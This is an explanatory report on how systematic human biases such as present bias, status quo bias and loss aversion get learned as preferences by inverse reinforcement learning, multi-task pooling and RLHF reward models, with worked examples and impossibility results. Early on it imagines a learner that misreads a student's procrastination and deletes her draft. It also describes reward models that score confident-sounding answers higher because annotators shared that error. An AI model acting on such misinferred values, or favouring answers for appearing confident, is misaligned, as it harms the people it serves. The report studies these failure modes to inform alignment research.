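# How Systematic Human Errors Get Learned as Preferences Across Many Tasks

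## Learning what people want from what they choose

Preference learning means inferring what people want from what they do, usually so that a machine can act on it. A program might use a driver's behavior to estimate how much she values speed relative to safety, or use thousands of comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers to estimate what makes an answer good. Engineers use this approach because it is hard to write a precise objective for most tasks that people care about. But people make errors, so their choices don't always reflect what they want. Some errors are random, but others go in the same direction every time, and a program that doesn't account for these can learn them as preferences.

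*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The obvious explanation is that she wanted to submit on time and underestimated the work. But the same events also fit a student who overestimated the work and would have liked to finish even later. A program that assumes she overvalues whatever is immediate might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake, and could then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

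Most people would pick the first reading because of what they know about students. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when each would submit. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, excluding four who still had not submitted two semesters later. Fewer than 30% submitted by the date they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half finished even by then. Students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer (the correlation was 0.77), so the forecasts were informative even though they were far too early.

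A choice based on such a forecast contains a *systematic error*, or *bias*, meaning that it departs from what the person would want on reflection, and in the same direction each time. This bias is not limited to theses. *Backward planning*, a later study of the same problem, cites underestimates of completion time across personal, academic and work-related tasks.

### Rewards, policies and planners

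A *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. For the student, submitting might be worth 20 and the writing might cost 6. A *policy* is the full pattern of what someone does in each situation. A *planner* is the procedure, biases included, that turns the person's reward function into a policy:

policy = planner(reward function)

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) works in reverse, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formally states the problem as inferring a reward function from a policy that an agent computed using that function. The *demonstrator* is the person, or simulated person, whose behaviour the learner observes.

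The learner sees only a person's behaviour and has to infer both what the person wants and how they plan. The competing explanations of the late paper all fit what the student did, but they differ in how much of it they attribute to her wishes and how much to her planning. An IRL method therefore has to assume something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that without such an assumption, any reward function can fit any behaviour.

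### The Boltzmann rule

The usual assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*: people choose better options more often, and their errors are only random. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r is the reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have chosen. The coefficient β measures consistency. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time. Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of evidence fit this one rule once the researcher specifies the options. In a comparison they are the two items on the screen; in a demonstration they are all the courses of action open to the person. The learner starts with a prior belief about the rewards, multiplies it by the probability of the observed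 choice under each candidate reward function, and rescales.

With two options the rule becomes

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose r(A) = 3, r(B) = 2 and β = 1. The person picks A with probability logistic(1), or about 73% of the time; at β = 3 it would be 95%. Slips are more common when the options are close in value, so a learner can infer the size of the gap from how often the person picks A. A perfectly consistent person would pick A every time, whether the gap was 0.1 or 10. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that Boltzmann choices can be arbitrarily more informative about rewards than perfectly rational ones.

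*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, applies the pairwise rule on a large scale. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then adapt a language model into a *reward model*, which outputs a single score for an answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the reward model's training from the Bradley-Terry model, in which each item has a positive strength p and A beats B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Setting p = e^r gives the pairwise rule above with β = 1. Training makes the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing a penalty of −log P(chosen over rejected) for each pair. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Developers then train the chatbot to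 produce answers that the reward model scores highly, including any that score highly because of errors the annotators shared.

### Why noise averages out and bias does not

If the same two options have a true gap of 1 and β = 1, the learner's estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 0.23 after 100 choices and about 0.02 after 10,000. The slips average out, and the share of choices for A settles at 73%, which the rule converts back into a gap of 1.

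Now suppose that B has a feature, such as a confident tone, that adds 2 points to its appeal at the moment of choice but that people would give no weight to on reflection. They pick A with probability logistic(1 − 2), or 27%. The learner's estimate of the gap settles at −1, again with a standard error of 0.02 after 10,000 choices. More data makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate, and the learner can't detect the error from these choices, because a true gap of −1 would produce the same ones. Pooling many tasks doesn't help if the tasks share the error.

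Lowering β, which treats people as more error-prone, can't fix this example. As long as A is truly better, the rule gives A at least half the choices at every β from zero up, so no setting yields 27%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that, in tests on several simulated biases, fitting β was useful but a tuned Boltzmann model could not always capture the biased behaviour. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that standard RLHF practice instead fixes β as a constant, and so treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise.

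The problem doesn't depend on the logistic curve either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions an alternative, random-utility models, in which a person's valuations shift at random before she picks the option she values most. If the model assumes these shifts average to zero, a consistent error in one direction still ends up in the estimated reward.

Chan and colleagues found in simulations that a learner which treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one which ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Even a model that predicts someone's behaviour accurately can get their values wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

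### Three biases

The thesis students were wrong about how long the work would take, which is a factual error. Present bias, status quo bias and inconsistent risk attitudes can distort choices even when people have the facts right.

*Present bias* is extra weight on rewards available now, which leads people to reverse their plans as time passes. In the usual formula, which O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, set out, a reward x periods away has the weight

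1 if x = 0, and b × δ^x if x > 0.

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor that applies once per period. The present-bias factor b, which lies between 0 and 1 for a present-biased person, shrinks every later reward by the same proportion, however far off it is. Economists write this factor as β and call this the β-δ model. This report uses b to avoid confusion with the unrelated Boltzmann coefficient.

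The standard example is a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People typically say they would wait for the $110, but when the thirtieth day comes some of them take the $100. With b = 0.7 and δ = 1, the two payments have weights of 70 and 77 in advance, so the person plans to wait. On the thirtieth day the weights are 100 and 77, so the person takes the $100. With b = 1 no value of δ produces this switch, because each extra day of delay always reduces a payment's weight by the same proportion. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against reading much into examples that use money, since people who can save or borrow needn't spend it on the day it arrives. Newer experiments use unpleasant work instead. Ordinary discounting is also a poor explanation of everyday impatience, because caring 1% less about tomorrow than about today would compound to a weight of 0.026 on a day one year off, which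 is more impatient than anyone is.

Present bias can also produce a last-minute paper. Suppose a student has nine days left and correctly forecasts the work involved. Submitting is worth 20 points to her later, less half a point for each day of delay, and writing takes 6 points of effort on the day she does it. She gives anything after today half weight (b = 0.5) and doesn't otherwise discount the future (δ = 1). Today, she values writing immediately at −6 + 0.5 × 20 = 4 and writing tomorrow at 0.5 × (−6 + 19.5) = 6.75, so she waits. The same comparison leads her to wait each day until the ninth, when she writes because she can't put it off any longer. Without present bias the values would be 14 and 13.5, and she would start at once. She delays partly because she expects to follow through tomorrow. Economists call such a person *naive*, and a person who foresees her own bias *sophisticated*.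 Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, find that naive people procrastinate when the costs are immediate and that sophistication reduces this.

Steinhardt and Evans tested two learners on a very similar case, in which a student, Alice, has nine days to do a task and works only on the last. The first learner allowed only for random noise in her choices. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finished on the final day, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had begun, because it could explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise. The second learner never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring, because it also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, which is closely related to the b-δ formula but has weights that fall off as 1/(1 + kx).

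Present bias is different from a short planning horizon, though the two are easy to confuse. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, a person with a horizon of h steps counts every reward within h steps equally and ignores everything beyond. If her horizon is one week, she has no preference between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, because she ignores both, and on the thirtieth day she waits for the $110. A present-biased person can take distant rewards into account, and may plan around her own bias. Evans and colleagues describe a sophisticated agent who takes the long way to a vegetarian café to avoid passing a doughnut shop. Someone who looked only a few steps ahead would have no reason to make that detour.

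*Status quo bias* is sticking with the current or default option more than its merits warrant. One can write it into the pairwise rule as a bonus s for whatever is already in place:

P(keep) = logistic(β(r(current) − r(new) + s))

If changing pension funds takes an afternoon of paperwork, the reward function should include the lost afternoon, and staying put to avoid it is not an error. A preference that changes when only the starting point changes is better evidence of bias. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, describe a related effect from a 1988 experiment in which two groups put a price on the same one-year delay. People who expected to receive a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to have it immediately, while people who expected it immediately wanted $126 to wait a year.

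*Inconsistent risk attitudes* are patterns of caution and risk-taking that no single set of values for the outcomes can explain. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, accounts for them partly through *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Chan and colleagues model loss aversion by replacing a gain r with log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size with −c × log(1 + r). For a coin toss that wins 20 or loses 10, the average of these values is +0.32 at c = 1, so the person accepts the bet. At c = 2 the average is −0.88, so she refuses, although the bet gains 5 on average.

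The theory also includes *probability weighting*, which means that people act on a distorted version of the odds, typically giving too much weight to small chances. If someone gives a 1% chance the weight that 5% should get, a ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1,000 seems worth 50, though its average payout is 10. The same person may then overpay for both lottery tickets and insurance. She can do this even when she knows the exact odds, so probability weighting differs from a false belief like the thesis students'.

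### Fitting a bias and calling it a mistake

An unknown quantity is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine its value. In the Boltzmann rule, β is not identifiable from choices alone, because only the product of β and the reward gap enters the formula. A 73% share for A fits β = 1 with a gap of 1 and β = 2 with a gap of 0.5 equally well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires a calibration reward function, meaning some rewards the researcher already knows.

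The present-bias parameters are easier to infer from choices, provided the learner knows how much the person enjoys or dislikes each outcome. Choices between today and tomorrow determine only the product b × δ. If that product is 0.7, the person might be present-biased (b = 0.7, δ = 1) or steadily impatient (b = 1, δ = 0.7). Choices between tomorrow and the day after determine δ alone, so the learner can calculate b from the two kinds of choice together. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that household finances involve both kinds, since credit-card borrowing depends heavily on b and saving for retirement depends mostly on δ.

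Even if data of this sort does settle b at 0.7, a machine that acts for the person still needs a way to decide whether 0.7 is a mistake. An assistant that treats the procrastinating student's present bias as an error would urge her to start on the first day, while one that treats it as a preference would leave her alone until the ninth. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour judging her welfare at b = 1, which is how she weighs costs and benefits well in advance, but they acknowledge that economists have no agreed criterion. Frederick and colleagues think it unclear whether any of the known departures from standard discounting are mistakes. They contrast these departures with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Many people who commit that fallacy recognise the error on reflection, whereas people who learn that their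 choices over time violate the standard model generally don't think they have done anything wrong.

Loss aversion raises the same difficulty. Chan and colleagues note that their loss-averse person behaves exactly like a rational one whose reward function already gives losses the extra weight. Her choices would be the same whether she is exaggerating her losses or really minds them that much.

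## Why pooling many tasks removes noise but keeps shared errors

A machine that helps someone with a new task usually has little evidence about what she wants from that task, but it may have plenty from her earlier ones. A *pooled prior* is a starting belief about a new task's rewards that the machine estimates from many earlier tasks. Pooling means the machine needs far fewer observations, but if she repeats an error in every task, the error enters the prior, and the machine expects it to be part of what she wants in the next task.

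### Estimating the average

Suppose a person has a true discount factor of δ = 0.95 per period and a present-bias factor of b = 0.7. She weights a reward one period away by 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. Offered 75 now or 100 next period, she takes the 75, because the 100 counts for only 66.5. Without the bias, the 100 would count for 95, and she would wait.

Suppose a learner watches her make choices like this in many tasks. In each one it finds the immediate amount that she treats as equal to 100 next period, divides by 100, and takes the result as a reading of her discount factor. The reading in task i is

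y_i = θ_i + e + noise_i

where θ_i is the discount factor she would want to apply in that task, e is the error that all the tasks share, and the noise averages zero. Here e = 0.665 − 0.95 = −0.285. The θ_i vary around a mean μ, since she may be more patient about some things than others. If τ is the standard deviation of the θ_i, σ is that of the noise, and both follow normal distributions, then

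y_i ~ Normal(μ + e, τ² + σ²).

The distribution of the readings depends only on the sum of the mean μ and the error e, so any set of readings is as probable under μ = 0.95 and e = −0.285 as under μ = 0.665 and e = 0. The average of n readings has a standard error of √((τ² + σ²)/n). As n grows, the standard error shrinks and the average approaches μ + e.

If she has the same discount factor in every task (τ = 0) and the noise is 0.10, the standard error is 0.02 after 25 tasks and 0.005 after 400. A learner that assumes e = 0 estimates her discount factor at 0.665, with a margin of error of 0.04 after 25 tasks and 0.01 after 400. The true value is 14 standard errors from the estimate after 25 tasks and 57 after 400.

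A more careful learner could treat e as unknown too, with prior means of about 0.90 for μ and 0 for e, and a standard deviation of 0.10 on each. From unlimited tasks, it learns that the sum is 0.665, which is 0.235 lower than it expected. Because it was equally unsure of both, it splits the shortfall evenly and estimates μ = 0.78 and e = −0.12. Each estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.07, which more tasks would not reduce. A learner that started with a standard deviation of 0.05 on μ would estimate μ = 0.85 from the same data.

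So neither μ nor e is identifiable from these readings. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that data can still shift beliefs about a nonidentifiable quantity, but here they do so only through the sum of μ and e. *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* (2010) works through a larger case, with eight parameters for four observations, where the likelihood again depends only on the identifiable part. Comparing models may not help either. If one model fixes e at zero, another leaves it free, and both start with the same beliefs about the sum, no set of readings changes the odds between them. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes a similar case, where the data have "zero ability to discriminate" between a model and a restricted version of it.

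### What a new task inherits

Now let her discount factor vary a little between tasks, with τ = 0.05. The standard errors hardly change (0.022 and 0.0056), and after many tasks the pooled prior for the next one has a mean of 0.665 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In this next task she happens to give a reading of 0.95, perhaps because nothing about it tempts her. The learner weights each piece of evidence by one over its variance, which is 400 for the prior and 100 for the reading:

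(400 × 0.665 + 100 × 0.95) / 500 = 0.722

A machine that acts on this estimate will treat 100 next period as worth 72 now, so it will choose 75 now for her, even though the only reading from this task implies a value of 95. A second reading of 0.95 would raise the estimate to 0.76 and reverse the decision. If her earlier tasks had looked more alike, with τ = 0.02, reversing it would take 11 such readings.

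So a shared error does the most damage when pooling is most useful, which is when the new task has little data and the earlier tasks closely resemble each other. An error that is the same in every task doesn't make the tasks look less alike, so it doesn't widen the learner's prior.

An error that varies from task to task makes her tastes look more varied than they are. Suppose she is more tempted by some immediate rewards than others, so that e has a standard deviation of 0.12 around its mean of −0.285. With several readings per task, the learner can separate noise within a task from differences between tasks. It finds a standard deviation between tasks of √(0.05² + 0.12²) = 0.13 and attributes all of it to variety in her tastes, though true tastes account for only 15% of the variance. The pooled mean is still 0.665. Because the prior is looser, the single reading of 0.95 now raises the estimate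 to 0.84, but estimates also follow each task's own error more closely. If the errors averaged zero across tasks, the learner would get μ right but still misjudge her in any task where she was strongly tempted.

### Conditions that switch the error off

The learner can estimate the error separately if some choices are known to be free of it. Choices between two delayed rewards are free of it because they depend on δ alone. Offered 75 in one period or 100 in two, the person values them at 49.9 and 63.2, so she waits, and the reading is 0.95. Delayed choices therefore estimate μ, and immediate ones estimate μ + e, so subtracting the first estimate from the second gives an estimate of e. If all the tasks share one discount factor, 25 tasks of each kind give e = −0.285 with a standard error of 0.028. Those 50 tasks are more informative about μ than 400 tasks that all involve immediate rewards.

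This works only if the learner keeps the two kinds of choice separate. A learner that fits a single discount factor to an equal mix of them gets about 0.81, which wrongly predicts that she will wait for the 100 in both cases. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves more generally that when the true process lies outside the learner's model, the learner's beliefs concentrate on whichever possibility in the model best predicts the data. That possibility can still be far from what the person wants. A researcher could notice that the model fits the mixed choices badly, but not when every task has an immediate reward, because the wrong model then fits perfectly.

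Separating b from δ still does not show which condition contains the mistake. The algebra works just as well if her immediate choices reflect what she wants and her delayed choices contain an error of +0.285. Someone who thinks people neglect the present when they plan would read the data that way.

Another option is to add a different kind of evidence, such as what the person says. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants the healthy avocado toast but almost always eats the cake. A learner that trusts her words and one that trusts her choices will both be confident, and at least one will be wrong. The paper proposes that a learner facing such a conflict should consider a wider range of possible rewards. But one of the paper's design goals is for the learner to put most of its belief on rewards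 that recommend the agreed behaviour when the sources agree, and it acknowledges that this could go wrong if both sources favour something undesirable. If someone underestimates a project, says it will take two weeks and schedules two weeks for it, her words and actions contain the same error, so their agreement makes the learner more confident but no more accurate.

### How multi-task IRL builds its priors

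Researchers developed multi-task IRL to reduce the number of human demonstrations needed, since these are expensive. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that one unknown distribution generates the reward functions of all the tasks. Their program samples many candidate distributions. From each candidate it draws a reward function and a consistency coefficient for every task, computes how probable these make the demonstrations under the Boltzmann rule, and weights the candidate accordingly. In one experiment, the simulated demonstrators erred only at random and gave a single 50-step demonstration per task. The program's advantage grew with the number of tasks, and its policies outperformed the demonstrators, as pooling should allow when errors are random. A version that assumed one reward function for all the tasks slowly got worse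 as tasks were added.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also call the Boltzmann rule awkward and hard to justify, and offer an alternative in which the program starts with a belief about how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. That belief covers the likely size of her errors but not their direction. The program still favours reward functions that make her behaviour look close to optimal, so a repeated error can become part of the learned reward.

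Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler method that closely matches the worked example. They fit each task's reward weights θ_i to its own demonstrations and add a penalty of

½ λ ‖θ_i − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the mean of the weights across all the tasks. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on θ̄, and a larger λ makes the prior tighter. With one quantity per task, λ plays the role of 1/τ², so τ = 0.05 corresponds to λ = 400.

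Gleave and Habryka tested this on a 9 × 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Three simulated demonstrators agreed about dirt, grass and lava but differed about gold and silver. The program was given 1,000 demonstrations from each of the first two and between 1 and 100 from the third. It found a near-optimal policy in all five runs after two demonstrations from the third, while ordinary IRL needed at least 50 even in its best run. Much of that speed plausibly came from what the demonstrators had in common, since the program could reuse what it had learned about lava from the first two. If all three had avoided lava more than they would want to on reflection, the program would have applied that excess caution to the third just as quickly. Results also varied more between runs at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.1, and Gleave and Habryka suggest that such a strong prior made the program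 too sensitive to the other demonstrators' behaviour.

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to neural networks that compute rewards from images. Its method, MandRIL, trains the network's starting weights so that, after a few small correction steps based on some of a task's demonstrations, the network predicts that task's other demonstrations well. Because the network takes only a few steps, its weights stay near where they started, so the starting weights act much like the mean of a prior. In the running example, two steps that each closed a tenth of the gap would move the estimate from 0.665 to 0.719, almost the same as the estimate from the prior with τ = 0.05. Xu and colleagues note that the match with a normal prior is exact only in simple cases and coarse for deep networks.

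MandRIL's tests took place in simulated houses, where an agent had to reach objects and sometimes carry them elsewhere. With five demonstrations per new task, it succeeded 77% of the time, against 65% for a network that started from scratch. A network whose training followed the average across earlier tasks succeeded 61% of the time, so this crude pooling worked less well than no pooling. Before seeing any demonstrations of the new task, MandRIL succeeded only 21% of the time, which shows that much of its later success depended on those demonstrations.

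The most recent version, *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026), pools the choices of many people who face the same environment. It models each person's choice probabilities as a personal mixture of a few shared patterns, then converts the patterns into rewards. It can then use the choices of people who have been in a situation to estimate how someone who hasn't would value it. In a recommendation task with 128 simulated people making 500 decisions each, its estimates for situations a person had never been in correlated at 0.78 with the true rewards, compared with 0.18 for a method that treated each person separately. A bias that everyone shares would easily fit this model as another pattern, present to the same degree in every mixture. The method would then attribute the bias to people even in situations where nobody had seen them act. Tran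 and colleagues say that tests on real behaviour are still to come.

None of these four methods includes a term for a consistent error, which amounts to setting e = 0.

### Sharing a reward or sharing a planner

Some methods go further and assume that part of the reward is identical in every task. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) describe a person who gets coffee, drives to work and talks to colleagues, and who has the same underlying concerns throughout, such as her health and her moral principles. Her reward in each task is a known part specific to that task plus an unknown part that never changes. They prove that a learner that can design the tasks itself will find the unknown part quickly, provided the person always acts optimally.

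The proof uses a binary search. In each state the person can stay or move to a reference state worth 0, and the learner varies the known reward for staying until it finds the point where she switches. If she leaves once that reward drops below −0.3, staying itself must be worth 0.3 to her. The unknown values lie between −1 and 1, so ten tasks narrow each of them to a range of 0.002. But if she has a status quo bias and acts as if staying were worth 0.2 more than it is, her switching point moves by 0.2 in every state. The search then returns values that are 0.2 too high, even though it has narrowed each one to a range of 0.002.

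Using more varied tasks does not remove an error that appears in all of them. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robot arms to do various jobs while moving at a target speed, and tried to learn the preference for that speed as a separate reward. A reward learned from one kind of job brought a new arm to 82–93% of the target speed on the same kind of job, but only to 20–50% on others. Training on several kinds at once produced a reward that transferred, because it discouraged the program from learning habits specific to one job. It does not discourage the program from learning a habit that appears in every job, so that habit is learned just as a value is.

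Shared errors can also be learned from what people avoid. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) infer safety rules from high-reward actions that an expert could have taken but did not. A robot might learn not to break plates by watching people work in a kitchen. With only one task, the program tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do, and using several tasks narrows the rule to what the experts consistently avoid. Loss-averse experts would consistently avoid gambles such as the coin toss that wins 20 or loses 10, so the program could learn to forbid those as well. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can earn at least as much as the expert while being about as safe, even if the expert is suboptimal, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the policy will capture the gains the expert wrongly passed up.

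The alternative is to share the planner and let the rewards differ. Shah and colleagues point out that earlier multi-task work did not try to infer biases. They assume that a person plans the same way in similar enough situations, so any explanation of her behaviour must use one planning procedure for all the tasks. In the running example, a planner with b = 0.7 explains both the immediate and the delayed choices with a single δ. An explanation based on her tastes alone needs a discount factor of 0.665 in some tasks and 0.95 in others.

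A shared planner isn't enough, because a person who always picks the best option behaves exactly like one who always picks the worst but has the opposite reward function. Shah and colleagues therefore add one of two assumptions. One is that the person is close to optimal, which rules out the reversed explanation but also pulls the learner toward e = 0. The other is that the learner already knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks. If it knows θ_i in 25 of them, then y_i − θ_i = e + noise in each, and averaging these differences estimates e with a standard error of 0.02. The learner can then subtract e in the remaining tasks, provided the person makes the same error there. Shah and colleagues call the shared planner a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, and their simulated test of it had mixed results.

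Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, also rely on tasks with known rewards, and say that multi-task IRL does not by itself handle demonstrations from people who plan badly. They train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. In the running example, the network would learn that a reading of 0.665 goes with a discount factor of 0.95. They prove that with enough data the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows, provided that people behave the same way in training and use. Other recent work models one bias at a time. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate from a driver's actions which objects she tends to overlook, and have tested the method on simulated drivers in real traffic scenes.

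Errors that recur across tasks are a problem for a learner that shares rewards, because they get into its prior, but they can help a learner that shares a planner, because measuring an error in one task gives it information about the next. Survey and market data can help to settle whether the same errors do recur.

### One reward model for many kinds of prompt

Developers who train a single reward model on coding questions, medical questions and requests for poems are also pooling tasks. The model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a feature that predicts annotators' choices on most kinds of prompt will tend to raise scores on the others, including kinds for which no annotator has compared answers. If a confident tone adds 2 points to an answer's appeal on every kind of prompt, the model fits the comparisons best by adding 2 points to the score of every confident answer.

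A reward model only partly resembles a pooled prior. A pooled prior includes an estimate of how much tasks differ, which determines how quickly new data override it. A standard reward model outputs one score without any measure of uncertainty, and it doesn't adjust to a new kind of prompt unless developers train it further. However, it takes the prompt as an input, so unlike the pooled mean in the worked example, it can learn that a confident tone wins over annotators in medical answers but makes no difference in code. The comparisons also come from many annotators, so an error has its full effect on the scores only if it is common among people as well as across tasks.

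*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match, because it treats each user of a chatbot as a separate task. Each user's reward model is a weighted combination of scoring functions that all users share, and the weights start at the same values for everyone. As in MandRIL, training adjusts these starting values so that a few comparisons from a user are enough to predict her other choices. A new user's reward model therefore starts with whatever earlier users had in common, including their shared errors, and her comparisons correct it only where she differs from them.

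Cai and colleagues also give extra weight in training to users whose choices the adapted model predicts badly, so that the majority doesn't dominate. Some of these users may not make the majority's mistake, while others have unusual tastes. The training procedure treats both groups alike because it measures only how well the model predicts their choices.

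## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a mistake from a preference

In the discounting example, delayed choices helped the learner only because it already assumed that the person wanted more money rather than less, and that her error did not affect those choices. Observing more behaviour, even in many kinds of situation, cannot replace assumptions like these.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers the most favourable case, in which a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He asks whether the machine could find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and thinks the problem is wide open even for someone who makes simple decisions in a toy world.

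The table already predicts her perfectly, so the model's predictions cannot be made more accurate. A machine that copied the table would do everything exactly as well as she does, mistakes included. To do better, it has to know which parts of her behaviour to discard, and predictive accuracy doesn't help identify them. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". Simple error models may be good enough for driving, but he doubts they would be for designing a city or running a company. Asking what the human brain optimizes doesn't help either, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success.

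Steinhardt and Evans point out that a person's beliefs are as hidden as her preferences. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew it was closed may infer that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may like the side effects.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

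Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of the difficulty. In their setup, a planner p turns a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, into a policy π. The learner knows π and how the environment works perfectly, so it can't learn anything more by watching. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

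Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. A person with this planner would act the same way whether she loved or hated the results, so her behaviour is no evidence about her rewards. This is an absurd account of a human being, but no observation of her behaviour could rule it out.

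Armstrong and Mindermann then describe three *degenerate* explanations, which fit any behaviour at all:

- An indifferent planner with zero reward. The person wants nothing, and would do the same things whatever she wanted.
- A greedy planner with a reward for whatever she did. The reward is 1 for the action that she takes in each state and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She never makes a mistake.
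- An anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward. Each action she takes is worth −1, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Everything she does is a mistake.

The anti-greedy explanation is the greedy one with both the planner and the reward function negated, and any explanation can be negated in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the negative planner flips the sign of the reward function and then plans as p would. Giving it −R flips the sign twice, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and the negated explanation fits the behaviour whenever the original does.

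The person in the discounting example takes the 75 when it is immediate and waits for the 100 when both payments are delayed. The table shows what an assistant would choose for her under the sensible explanation, that she is a present-biased planner, and under four others that fit her choices equally well.

| Explanation | Her mistakes | 75 now or 100 next period | 75 in one period or 100 in two |
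|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased planner, values money | Taking the 75 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with both parts negated | Waiting for the 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | None | Either | Either |
| Greedy planner, reward for what she did | None | 75 | 100 |
| Anti-greedy planner, opposite reward | Both choices | 100 | 75 |

Each of the four possible combinations of choices is the best one under some explanation that fits her behaviour perfectly.

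### How badly an assistant could do

A policy's *regret* is the most reward that any policy could have earned minus the reward it earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for learners that observe a corrupted reward. According to this bound, whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

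The assistant's regret under a reward function R and its regret under the negative, −R, add up to the gap between the best and worst totals that R allows, so at least one of them is at least half that gap. Suppose there are two options, and the assistant knows only that one is worth 1 and the other −1. If it picks one, it could lose 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1, half of that, whichever option is better. So in this example, however long the assistant watches the person, it cannot guarantee a better result than a coin toss would.

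This is a worst-case bound. An assistant with a reason to think −R unlikely would expect much less regret, but that reason has to come from something other than the behaviour.

### Why simple explanations are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor favours the three degenerate explanations rather than ruling them out. Results of this kind, which computer scientists call No Free Lunch theorems, usually stop being a problem once the learner favours simple explanations, as scientists do when many theories fit their data.

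They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Running a compatible planner on its reward function also produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than that. The indifferent planner consists of the policy's program plus an instruction to ignore the reward. The greedy explanation adds to the same program a planner that searches for the highest reward and a rule that gives 1 to actions matching the program's output and 0 to all others. If the additions take 100 bits in each case, both degenerate explanations are 1,000,100 bits long, close to the minimum.

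A sensible explanation has to contain more, because it implies how large the person's errors are in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, change how much they will pay for goods. Besides including anchoring, the explanation has to account for why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for this person. If such details took 5,000 bits beyond the policy, a prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would favour the degenerate explanations by a factor of 2^4,900.

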